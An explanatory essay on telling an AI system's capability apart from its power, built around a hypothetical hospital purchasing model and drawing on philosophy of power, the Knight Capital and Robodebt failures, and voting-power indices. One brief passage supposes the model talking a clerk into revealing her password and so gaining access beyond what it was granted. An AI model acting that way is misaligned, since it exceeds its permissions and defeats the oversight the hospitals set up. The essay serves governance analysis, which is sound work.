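# Separating an AI system's capability from its power over the world

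## What capability and power mean for an AI system

An AI system's capability is how well it performs a kind of task when it has the tools and conditions that the task needs. Its power is what it can bring about in its actual situation, whether or not it ever does so. People often have one without the other. An employee who is able to negotiate a contract may still need the signature of a manager who negotiates poorly. The difference is easier to miss in AI systems because developers publish test scores, which measure capability, while power depends largely on things outside the software, such as the accounts the system can use, the people who check its work and the institutions that rely on it.

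The distinction now matters in practice because AI agents, which use software tools to take actions as well as answer questions, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That estimate comes from the nonprofit METR, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also describe capabilities as getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Agents remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

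### One model in three deployments

Imagine that a group of 40 hospitals wants to use an AI model for purchasing. The model completes 95% of a test of purchasing tasks, such as finding a supplier for a surgical dressing, comparing offers and filling in a correct order. The group could use the model in several ways.

In deployment A, the model drafts orders, and a clerk must approve each one. In deployment B, the model places orders itself, up to 5,000 euros each and 50,000 euros a day. In deployment C, it runs all of the group's purchasing, worth 400 million euros a year, and the staff who used to do this work have left.

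A deployment is one model placed in one setting, with particular tools, users, accounts and oversight. A permission is an action the deployment lets the system take directly. In A, the model has permission only to write drafts; in B, it also has permission to send orders, under two ceilings.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the purchasing test | 95% | 95% | 95% |
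| What the model may do directly | Write drafts | Place orders within the ceilings | Place all orders |
| Most it may spend in a year without a person's approval | Nothing | About 18 million euros | 400 million euros |
| People who could take the work back | The clerks | The buyers who handle everything else | None on the staff |

No one could tell from the test score alone which deployment it came from, but the consequences of a failure differ a great deal. The model fails one test task in twenty. In A, a clerk has a chance to catch a bad order. In B, a bad order costs at most 5,000 euros, and in C, it could be a contract for scanners.

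Moving from B to C removes both the ceilings and the staff. Removing the ceilings expands what the model is permitted to do. Losing the staff doesn't change its permissions, but it also adds to the model's power, because nobody remains who knows how to order the insulin and managers who dislike the model's choices can no longer just switch it off.

Power can also grow while every permission stays the same. Suppose the clerk in deployment A faces 300 drafts a day and starts approving them without reading them. The model still has permission only to draft, but the hospitals now buy whatever it drafts. They have handed over more power than they meant to, so it helps to define intended and actual power separately. Granted power is what a system can bring about by using its permissions as its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) intended. Effective power is everything it can bring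 about, including through other people and programs and by exceeding its permissions.

Companies already make choices much like the one between A and B. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates an AI system on two five-level scales, one for what it can technically do and one for how much the company authorises it to do. One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It reaches the fourth level of capability, but the company runs it at the third level of authorisation, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data downstream. A second system helps engineers review some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment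 is down the well. The company could restrict the first system to giving advice, and later restore its authorisation, without reassessing its capability.

This scheme's second scale records permission, which is only part of power. Zheng and colleagues note that bad advice can degrade human decisions. If the engineers came to follow the advisory system without checking it, its effective power would rise while its authorised level stayed the same. The scheme also treats capability as an upper limit on the autonomy that a company should allow. That is a sensible rule, but a careless hospital group could still give deployment C to a model that completes 60% of the test tasks, and that model would have a great deal of power and rather little capability.

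### Power to and power over

Political philosophers also distinguish "power to", the ability to produce an outcome, from "power over", the ability to change what another agent does, wants, believes or can choose. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) illustrates power over with Alice, who wants corporate secrets from Bob, an employee of a competing firm. She can threaten to have his arm broken, so that he can no longer keep silent unharmed. She can hack his computer and get his emails whatever he decides. Or she can show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, and so change what he believes and wants. This last method is also an exercise of power over him, though it involves no force and perhaps no dishonesty. Saying that Alice exercises power over Bob does not imply that she acts wrongly.

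In the hospital example, the model in deployment B has the power to turn the group's money into deliveries. In C it also has considerable power over people. A small supplier that sells mainly to these hospitals must accept almost any terms the model sets, and nurses can choose only among the gloves it has bought. Even in A the model has some power over the clerk, who sees only the offers it selected. The table's spending row, where A scores nothing, omits this power.

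Lazar observes that some writers use "power to" so broadly that it just means ability. Power in that sense is hard to tell apart from capability. The definitions used here separate the two by assuming different conditions for each. In deployment A, test results show that the model is able to place an order correctly, but it has no power to place one unless the clerk agrees.

It is also unclear whose power this is. For Lazar, a system that only applies rules under the effective control of its designers or operators is their tool, and the power is theirs. A system that has learned its own behaviour, and that works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, may hold power itself. The managers clearly control deployment B, because they can lower the ceilings any morning. It is much less clear that they control C, where the buyers are gone. Describing power as what a system can bring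 about doesn't settle whose power it is, or whether power fundamentally consists of resources, relations between agents or a position that others depend on.

### Autonomy, agency and efficacy

Writers on AI agents use several terms related to power, but none means exactly the same thing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper keeps the model, its tools, its computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and varies only the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help with a search or a summary. At the highest, the user only observes. Autonomy is therefore a design decision, and an agent's capability does not determine it.

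An AI agent can have high autonomy and almost no power. Feng and colleagues mention an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which processes sums in the background all day without supervision. They describe it as high in autonomy and low in agency. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which shrinks when an agent has few tools. An agent that has many tools but stops to consult its user has less autonomy than the calculator agent, but far more effect once the user agrees.

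Efficacy is closer to power. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define it as an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. For example, they contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They add that the profile of one underlying model may "vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings, as it does across deployments A, B and C. However, they offer their grades of efficacy as rules of thumb for sorting broad kinds of system in advance. Power, as used here, is a property of a particular system in a particular place, and it depends on details such as whether the clerk reads the drafts.

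Most evaluations of an agent's autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria researchers apply to agents.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Much of the confusion between capability and power goes back to a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and condensed their common features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still lists it among the main definitions.

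On a quick reading, the sentence makes more powerful agents more intelligent by definition, because it ranks agents by how many goals they can achieve in how many areas of life, and heads of state can achieve a great many. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls offering much the same definition in conversation and having to concede that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person in history. Patel argues that such people owe their power largely to trust and to authority, a recognised right to decide or command. The opposite case is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

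Treating capability and power as the same thing turns a prediction about AI into a tautology. If "intelligence" already includes power, more intelligent systems will be more powerful by definition, and the hospital group learns nothing from hearing so. If the word means only capability, the prediction could turn out false. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, dispute it with critics such as the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

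The mathematical version of the definition is less open to the quick reading. Legg and Hutter write the intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent π is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each environment μ returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The set E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, collects a high reward in the chess environment but very little elsewhere, so its weighted sum is very low.

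Deployments A, B and C are three environments in this sense. The permissions belong to the environment because they determine what happens when the model sends the instruction to buy. The model may earn a different reward in each deployment, but Υ is a sum over all environments, so it stays the same wherever the hospitals deploy the model. Stalin's capability would likewise depend on what he could achieve in environments that contain no Soviet state. Power concerns only the actual environment. V does not measure power even there, because V counts the reward that an agent's behaviour earns, while power includes outcomes that the agent could produce but never does.

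Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success in a story about banknotes. A questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. In the thirteenth round, without warning, he will shoot any player who says yes. An intelligent player has seen the pattern by then and says yes, while a less intelligent one may have missed it, say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, but whether it succeeds also depends on circumstances the player doesn't know about.

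Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition does not fully separate capability from power. They refuse to adjust an agent's score for the resources it uses. A rat with human problem-solving abilities, they remark, would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. An agent that scores highly because it uses an enormous amount of computing therefore keeps its full score. But an agent can also own computing, be denied it or use it to get its way, and many people would count it as a form of power. The equation needs a line between the agent and its surroundings, and someone has to decide which side the hardware is on. The definition of capability at the start of this section handles tools by stipulating which ones the system has. In the purchasing test, the model gets a catalogue, a budget and a working order form, and it completes 95% of the tasks with them, whether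 or not any hospital ever gives it the same things.

The first remaining question is whether capability and power are distinct, or whether the model's power in deployment C is just its capability with the obstacles removed. If they are distinct, the second is whether anyone can measure them separately, since testing the model alone yields 95% every time and studying only the hospitals would not show what the model can do. The third is whether the hospitals can limit one without the other, keeping a model that is very good at purchasing while making sure it cannot decide what 40 hospitals buy.

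## The difference between an ability and the chance to use it

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished ability, which is what someone could do in suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do in actual conditions. In deployment A, the hospitals' model has the ability to order a scanner but not the ableness, and in deployment C it has both. The model's capability and the obstacles to using it can change separately, even if we describe its power in C as just its capability with the obstacles removed.

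Capability is a graded kind of ability. Power is close to ableness, extended to whatever a system can get done through other people and programs. Some theorists use "power" for both ability and ableness, so reserving it for ableness is a choice, but without that distinction there is no short way to say what changed between A and C.

Philosophers who study abilities in general make nearly the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball. She has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to do it. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. Vranas (2007) contrasts ability (skills, physical capacities and knowledge) with opportunity (a situation that allows their use). A chess player may have the ability to beat an opponent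 who usually wins, but she has the opportunity only if the two have a game scheduled.

There is some disagreement about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On the other, which the encyclopedia credits to Maier, having a general ability just means having the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. Tests of AI models fit Maier's view better because they don't measure a general ability directly. Each task puts the model in a situation where it has what it needs, and the score is the share of those situations in which it succeeds.

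The word "capability" can mislead here, because it means something much closer to power in the capability approach, a way of assessing people's lives that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that Sen's capabilities are real freedoms, which a person has only with all the means needed to do or be the thing in question. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach further, distinguishes internal capabilities, a person's developed traits and skills, from combined capabilities, which are those skills plus the social and political conditions for using them. People who have learned to argue about politics but whose government jails its critics have the internal capability for political speech and lack the combined one. A developer's test of a model measures something like an internal capability.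 Sen's own term is closer to combined capability, and Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that Sen's capabilities reduce to the power of individuals.

Ableness exists whether or not anyone uses it. Morriss and Dowding call the belief that power exists only while somebody exercises it the exercise fallacy. In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti (2015) connects this fallacy with an old complaint against political scientists who looked for power only in visible acts and so missed people who could keep a subject off the agenda without doing anything. He also compares power to the capacity to play music, which we can observe only when someone plays but which is different from the playing itself.

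An auditor would commit the fallacy by reading a year of orders from deployment C, finding only gloves and dressings, and concluding that the model had power only over those. The model could have bought scanners on any day of that year. To learn about its power, the auditor needs to know which orders the suppliers and the bank would have accepted, as well as which orders the model placed.

### A pianist without a piano

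A concert pianist stuck in an airport without a piano still has the ability to play. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, describes abilities as stable features of a person that can lie dormant, while opportunities to use them depend on the person's circumstances. Abilities also come in degrees, so the pianist is better able to play than a beginner sitting at a keyboard, even though only the beginner has the chance to play at that moment.

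The nearest equivalent in AI is a strong model stored on a disconnected computer that nobody uses. It may be able to complete 95% of the purchasing tasks, but it can't bring anything about. If engineers copied the file to a machine connected to the hospitals' accounts, the model's power would increase sharply without any change to the file. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls what stays the same a "narrow" ability, which depends only on a thing's internal constitution, so exact duplicates share it. Copies of one model in A, B and C therefore have the same narrow abilities but different "wide" abilities, which also depend on their surroundings.

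Complete isolation is rare, however. Once somebody reads what the model writes, the model has some chance of changing what that person does.

### Simple programs with great power

Systems with great power but little capability are easy to document, because they have already cost people a great deal of money. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program contained a disused component, Power Peg, which had once counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled an order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. On that server, a setting meant to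 start the new code started Power Peg instead.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what followed on 1 August 2012. The server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each of them, however many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and bets of about $3.15 billion against 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million. The trades also affected people who had no dealings with the firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

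Power Peg was supposed to fill an order and then stop. Once it lost its counter, it could no longer stop, which made it less capable at its task but able to do far more damage. It placed millions of orders in 45 minutes, which no human trader could have done, but speed at sending orders is a different capability from skill at filling them. The program failed badly at filling orders, which was the task Knight's customers had paid for.

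The rest of its power came from Knight's arrangements. The program had a direct connection to the market and traded with the firm's money. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, but had not linked it to any control that would stop new orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error in Power Peg to a group of staff, who generally did not review such messages. The faulty code had been on Knight's servers since 2005, and someone judging its power by its record would have concluded that it had none.

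Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler methods. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid welfare recipients, relying heavily on income averaging, which treats a year's earnings as if they had arrived evenly. Suppose a student earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, then stops work and lives on a benefit until June. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the tax year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned money while on the benefit and to owe some of the benefit back. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for the many recipients without standard full-time hours, especially students.

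The government used this division sum to claim $1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. It recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report. The commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that automated decisions in general come with a clear path to review for the people affected, published rules that independent experts could examine, and possibly a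 body to audit such systems. A right of review reduces a program's power over people even if its calculations don't improve.

Power with little capability is possible even if simple software doesn't count as powerful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records that officials kept Robodebt running until November 2019, although it had met heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Since they could have stopped it, the power was plausibly theirs, and the software, which did a division sum, was their tool. This is less plausible for Knight, where nobody intended the trades and the staff spent 45 minutes failing to stop them. A stricter definition would exclude both programs. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert defines agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and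 neither program could choose anything. But the manager who negotiates poorly, and whose signature the contract needs to be valid, has power even by this definition.

The two programs did need some abilities. Power Peg could send an order, and the Australian software could divide by 26. If a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity, nothing can have the specific ability to do something without the general ability to do it. The Knight and Robodebt cases show that a program can have power without being capable at the task people wanted done. Filling an order correctly takes more skill than sending one, but sending orders was enough to move the market.

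### Which conditions count as suitable

The distinction so far relies on the phrase "suitable conditions", which is its weakest point for AI systems. Suppose the purchasing model completes 95% of its test tasks when it has a searchable catalogue and an hour for each task. It completes 70% with ten minutes per task, and 40% without the catalogue. Adding the hospitals' ordering rules to its instructions might raise any of these scores. Each score is a correct measurement of the same model, so "its capability at purchasing" has no definite value until somebody chooses the test conditions. The choice is awkward because tools, time and instructions also differ between deployments, where they help determine the model's power.

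Extreme choices about what a model is given make the distinction useless, because every model has zero capability with no instructions and no computer to run on, and every model can do everything with a helper who does all the work. Between these extremes, it is often unclear whether a tool gives the model a chance to use its skill or supplies the skill itself. A piano gives a pianist the chance to play, while a player piano, which plays from a roll of punched paper, lets a complete beginner produce a Chopin piece. A model with access to a catalogue is like the pianist, but a model that can pass its tasks to a stronger model is more like the beginner at the player piano. In that case, the test measures the two models together, and its result should name both.

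This problem also arises outside AI. Dowding observes that we call a cup fragile because of how it behaves at the temperatures at which we handle cups, and that a scientific definition would have to state the temperature. In an earlier paper, *Ableness and ability* (1990), Dowding argued that Morriss's distinction fails logically, though a similar normative distinction remains important for understanding power and liberty. His test case is a committee member whose vote happens to decide the result. The political theorist Brian Barry held that this voter has power as ableness but not as ability. Dowding replied that she has neither. Every member has a vote, and hers is decisive only because of how the others' preferences happen to line up. She can use her vote powerfully once she realises that it is decisive.

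His example suggests that the actual conditions need to be described as carefully as the suitable ones. If a purchasing committee splits evenly on Tuesday and follows the model's advice, that advice determines what the hospitals buy. But if the committee usually agrees before it consults the model, the advice determines very little over a year. A statement about the model's power should therefore specify a period and a setting, much as a statement about its capability should list the tools it has.

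The line is still not arbitrary, because testers can publish the tools, time and instructions along with the score, and keep them the same when they compare models. The right conditions depend on the purpose of the test. The hospital group wants to know how the model performs with the group's own untidy catalogue. The philosopher Simon Kittle would call an ability that survives only in a narrow range of circumstances, such as with a perfectly tidy catalogue, a "local" one. A developer worried about misuse has reason to choose the most favorable conditions that a determined user could arrange. In either case, the test can include a working order form so that the model can try to place an order, but leave out the clerk's consent, since whether a real clerk would agree is a fact about the model's power.

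### Skills that create their own chances

Some abilities help their owner get the chance to use all the others. A pianist in an airport, for example, might persuade a lounge manager to unlock a piano. For an AI system, the obvious abilities of this kind are persuading people and getting into computer accounts. It is harder to say whether these are capabilities or already forms of power.

The philosopher Rainer Forst, as Gilabert explains, defines power as the capacity to motivate someone to think or do what they otherwise would not have, whether by good reasons or bad ones, so he would count persuasion as power. Gilabert objects that this definition leaves out physical force, but he accepts that influence through reasons is a large part of power. Parietti goes further and treats persuasion as necessary for any power, because even organised violence requires someone to persuade the people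 who carry it out.

Forst's definition still requires a particular person to be persuaded. A model that changes the minds of most volunteers in a laboratory study has shown an ability, but those volunteers agreed to listen and had nothing to hand over. Whether it can get the clerk in deployment A to approve a bad order depends on whether she reads its explanations and has a colleague to ask. So Morriss's distinction applies to persuasion too, because a model can be skilled at persuading, which is a capability, without being able to persuade this clerk, which is power. The gap between the two is unusually small, though, because a persuader needs only a listener, and nearly every deployment provides one.

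Skill at obtaining access works in much the same way. A model that is good at breaking into accounts has no power over a network it cannot reach. But if the model in deployment A could talk the clerk into revealing her password, it would already have the power to place orders in two steps, even before it asked her. The hospitals would have given it permission only to draft, but its effective power would include the clerk's whole account. A more persuasive model in the same deployment would have more power with the same permissions.

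The model on the disconnected computer could improve from 60% to 95% without gaining any power, and the move from A to C adds a great deal of power without changing the score. Capability and power are therefore different properties, since each can change while the other stays fixed. But these cases don't show that the two vary independently in practice. A hospital group, for example, is more likely to hand its whole budget to a model that scores 95% than to one that scores 60%.

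## Power as the possession of resources

When the hospital group moves its model from deployment A to deployment C, it gives the model a budget, an ordering account and the group's purchasing records. Resource-based theories treat such resources as power itself, or at least as the best measure of it. These theories are appealing in practice because an auditor can count money and passwords before anything goes wrong.

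The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this view in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), where he defined a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others, which he called instrumental, include riches, reputation and friends. He counted servants and friends as power because their strength is added to one's own. People acquire instrumental powers through their natural ones or by luck, and can use them to acquire more. Hobbes compared this growth to a heavy body that speeds up as it moves. Some writers on AI similarly argue that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources.

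Hobbes's list of powers already includes capability, since prudence and eloquence are skills. But he rated the sciences a "small Power", because only someone who has learned a science can recognise it in another person. Reputation can give power without such understanding. A hospital manager who can't judge a purchasing model's orders may still give it a budget because its developer published a score of 95%. In Hobbes's terms, the model then has a reputation as well as a skill, and it could have either without the other.

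### Measuring what states hold

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' competition for power and security, apply the same idea to countries. The realist John Mearsheimer defines power as only the assets and material resources available to a state, and rejects definitions based on who prevails. He measures wealth separately from military power because, although the two are closely connected, a state's wealth is a poor guide to its military strength.

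The most widely used index of this kind is the Composite Index of National Capability. "Capability" here means what a state holds, rather than how well it does anything. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set on the world's states from 1816 to 2022, builds the index from six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each indicator, the compilers work out the state's share of the world total, and then they average the six shares:

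$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Here x is the amount of resource k that state i holds, and the lower sum is the total of that resource across all states. A state with 30% of the world's military spending, 10% of its soldiers, 20% of its energy use, 20% of its iron and steel and 5% of each population figure would score 0.15. A state would score 1 only if it held the world's entire supply of every resource, including all of its soldiers and people. The United States came closest in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation for software that political scientists use to handle these data.

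A simple average makes the index easy to compute but sensitive to errors in each of its parts. An earlier version listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. When Correlates of War corrected that number, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The index also has no indicator for skill, so two armies of the same size and budget count equally even if one is badly led.

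The political scientist Michael Beckley has a different complaint. He argues that such indicators exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations because they measure gross resources, without deducting what a country spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He prefers net resources, meaning what is left over for use abroad. Nobody publishes that figure, so he approximates it by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person.

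The two approaches rank nineteenth-century China and Britain differently. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China produced nearly twice as much as the United Kingdom, but with more than eleven times as many people. China therefore ranks well ahead on total output. But its output per person was only about a sixth of Britain's, so on Beckley's measure it had about a third of Britain's resources. That ranking fits better with the two Opium Wars, both of which China had lost to Britain by 1860. Two wars are weak evidence for a formula, and the multiplication doesn't subtract any costs. Still, any agent with upkeep to pay has fewer resources to use as it chooses. If deployment C's 400 million euros must cover the gloves, dressings and insulin that 40 hospitals need every year, the model has much less than 400 million to spend freely.

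### Expertise and information as resources

Indices of national power leave out skill, but lists of the resources people use to influence one another usually include it. In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven defined social power as the potential to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and identified five bases of it. Coercive power rests on threats, and reward power on the ability to give people what they want. Legitimate power rests on authority. Referent power comes from being someone others admire or identify with, and expert power from being someone they think knows more than they do. In 1965 Raven added informational power, which rests on the content of what someone tells others.

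The model in deployment A can't threaten the clerk or pay her, but it may have expert and informational power over her. It has expert power if she approves its recommendation of a surgical dressing because the model is usually right about dressings. It has informational power if she approves because it has shown her that a rival product costs twice as much per dressing. She could then keep ordering the cheaper dressing after the hospital had switched the model off, because she now knows the prices herself. For the same reason, informational power is easily used up, since the model can't influence her again by telling her the same prices.

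Capability is therefore a source of power on French and Raven's list, although expert power depends on what the clerk believes about the model. If the model improves from 60% to 95% without her noticing, it gains no expert power over her, and if it gets worse, it may keep its expert power until she finds out. Informational power depends more on real skill, because the model has to find something true and useful, or at least convincing, to tell her.

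### Resources that fail in another setting

States with more resources often lose to states with fewer. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin called this the "paradox of unrealized power", with the American defeat in Vietnam particularly in mind. Those who measure power by resources can reply that the stronger side lacked the skill or will to use its power, like a card player who plays a good hand badly. Baldwin thought the loser more often had resources suited to a different contest, like a player holding an excellent bridge hand in a game of poker.

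According to Baldwin, whether something is a power resource depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. Oil and uranium gave nobody power before people had a use for them. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little help in rescuing the *Pueblo* on short notice after North Korea seized the American ship in 1968. A resource can even become a liability. He remarked that threatening voters with a nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in an election for mayor of New Haven. In deployment C, a budget of 400 million euros makes a glove supplier eager to please, but it may lead the only maker of a rare drug to ask for a higher price.

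Analysts who count the wrong resources can always avoid admitting the error by blaming a country's failure on its leaders' lack of skill or will. Baldwin illustrated this by imagining someone puzzled that a country with so many two-headed goats could have lost a world war. He would treat skill as one more resource and include it in the estimate from the start, along with the chance that the leaders will care enough to act.

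Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, tried to measure national power with a formula. He added points for population and territory, the economy, and the military, then multiplied the total by a score for strategy and will. The United States got 35 points and the Soviet Union 67.5, partly because Cline gave high strategy scores to countries with clear plans for expansion. Baldwin objected that the formula still produced one number per country for all purposes. That number gave little indication that resources that influence one government might be useless against another.

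Baldwin's objection is strongest for specialised resources. He accepted that some resources, such as money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises, are useful in most situations, although he thought that no political resource transfers between settings nearly as well as money does in a market. The disagreement is partly about which assumption to start from. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye also doubted that power transfers easily, but they began from theories that assume it does and looked for exceptions. Baldwin would assume that a resource works only in its own setting until someone shows otherwise. For an AI system, the better assumption probably depends on the resource. Money and general-purpose computing power have many uses, while a password to a hospital ordering system gives access only to that system.

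### The vehicle fallacy and the single vote

Morriss, who distinguished ability from ableness, thought that counting resources measures the wrong thing even in the right setting. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle of that power, the thing it rests on, but the power itself is the whisky's capacity to make someone drunk. How drunk a glass makes someone also depends on the drinker. Morriss called reducing power to its vehicle the vehicle fallacy, and someone who says that a rich man's power is simply his money commits it. The political scientist Robert Dahl had similarly separated the base of power from its amount.

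Dowding replied in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that this is not a fallacy if we measure resources relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on how much money other people have. A bidder with 10,000 euros controls an auction in which nobody else has more than 5,000, but cannot compete with the same sum when everybody else has a million.

Having many votes does not guarantee power over the outcome. Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, uses a well-known example in which three players hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index measures a player's power by counting how often the player is critical, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without that player's votes. By this measure, the players with 49 votes and 1 vote have equal power, because each is critical only in a two-player coalition with the first player. *The Banzhaf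 Model*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, applies the test to the 2012 US presidential election. The winning side had 332 electoral votes and needed 270, so California was not critical, even with 55 votes.

Call the three players Ana (50 votes), Ben (49) and Cy (1). They can form three winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical players |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 99 | Ana, Ben |
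| Ana and Cy | 51 | Ana, Cy |
| Ana, Ben and Cy | 100 | Ana |

Ben and Cy together have only 50 votes, one too few to win. If all three form a coalition, either Ben or Cy could leave and the remaining two would still win. Ana is therefore critical to three winning coalitions, and Ben and Cy to one each. Cy has as much power as Ben, with a forty-ninth as many votes.

Now suppose the players raise the quota from 51 to 52. Ana and Cy can no longer win together, so every winning coalition needs both Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben are each critical twice, and Cy is never critical. Nobody has gained or lost a vote, but Cy has no power left and Ben has as much as Ana.

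This example supports Morriss against anyone who just counts votes. It also shows that computing shares, as the national index does, is not enough for Dowding's correction, because Ben's share is 49% and Cy's is 1% under either quota. To value a vote, we need to know how many votes everyone has and the rule for winning. Dowding does suggest identifying resources with the rules of the game, and he treats the way other people's preferences line up as luck.

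Even with full information, someone must choose which index to use. A player's score on the Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings of the players in which adding that player's votes turns a losing group into a winning one. With a quota of 51, Ana does this in four of the six orderings, and Ben and Cy again tie, with one each. Ana's share of the power is therefore two thirds, compared with three fifths on the Banzhaf index. The indices can differ far more than this. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, by Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, compares the combined power of players who have several votes with their share of the votes. The ratio of power to vote share never exceeds a small constant on the Shapley–Shubik index, but it has no upper limit on the Banzhaf index.

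The choice has practical consequences where officials set the weights. De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) used New York State as a case study for the reverse problem, choosing weights that give each member the intended power under a fixed quota. They found that the ordinary Banzhaf index can produce results there that would make many observers "cry foul", and proposed an adaptive version to avoid them. The order of voting may also matter. Dowding cites studies of state supreme courts in the United States, where each judge had one vote but decisions sided with the first voters more often when judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order.

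Dowding's reply succeeds, though it removes much of the appeal of counting resources. An auditor can quickly list a player's votes, but to find out how much power they give the player, she has to study the other players and the rules, which are rarely written down outside formal voting.

### What an AI system can hold

An AI system legally owns nothing, but it can use computing power, money, credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts), data, running copies of itself, and people who act on its requests. Suppose an auditor scores each of these resources from 0 to 2 for the hospitals' model. A 0 means the model can't use the resource without a person's approval, a 1 means it can use the resource within a limit, and a 2 means it can use as much as the hospitals' purchasing involves. In all three deployments, the group's contract with the developer fixes the computing power and the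 number of copies.

| Resource | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Credentials | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computing power | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People who act on its requests | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The order is right, and the auditor could work it out from contracts and account settings without testing the model. The totals mean little because they weight all six resources equally, as the national index does with its indicators. Deployment A scores three points even though its model can't buy any supplies. Baldwin would also ask what the model is supposed to be able to do. The money row matters most for its power over suppliers, but the data row would matter more if the model could leak the hospitals' prices to a competitor.

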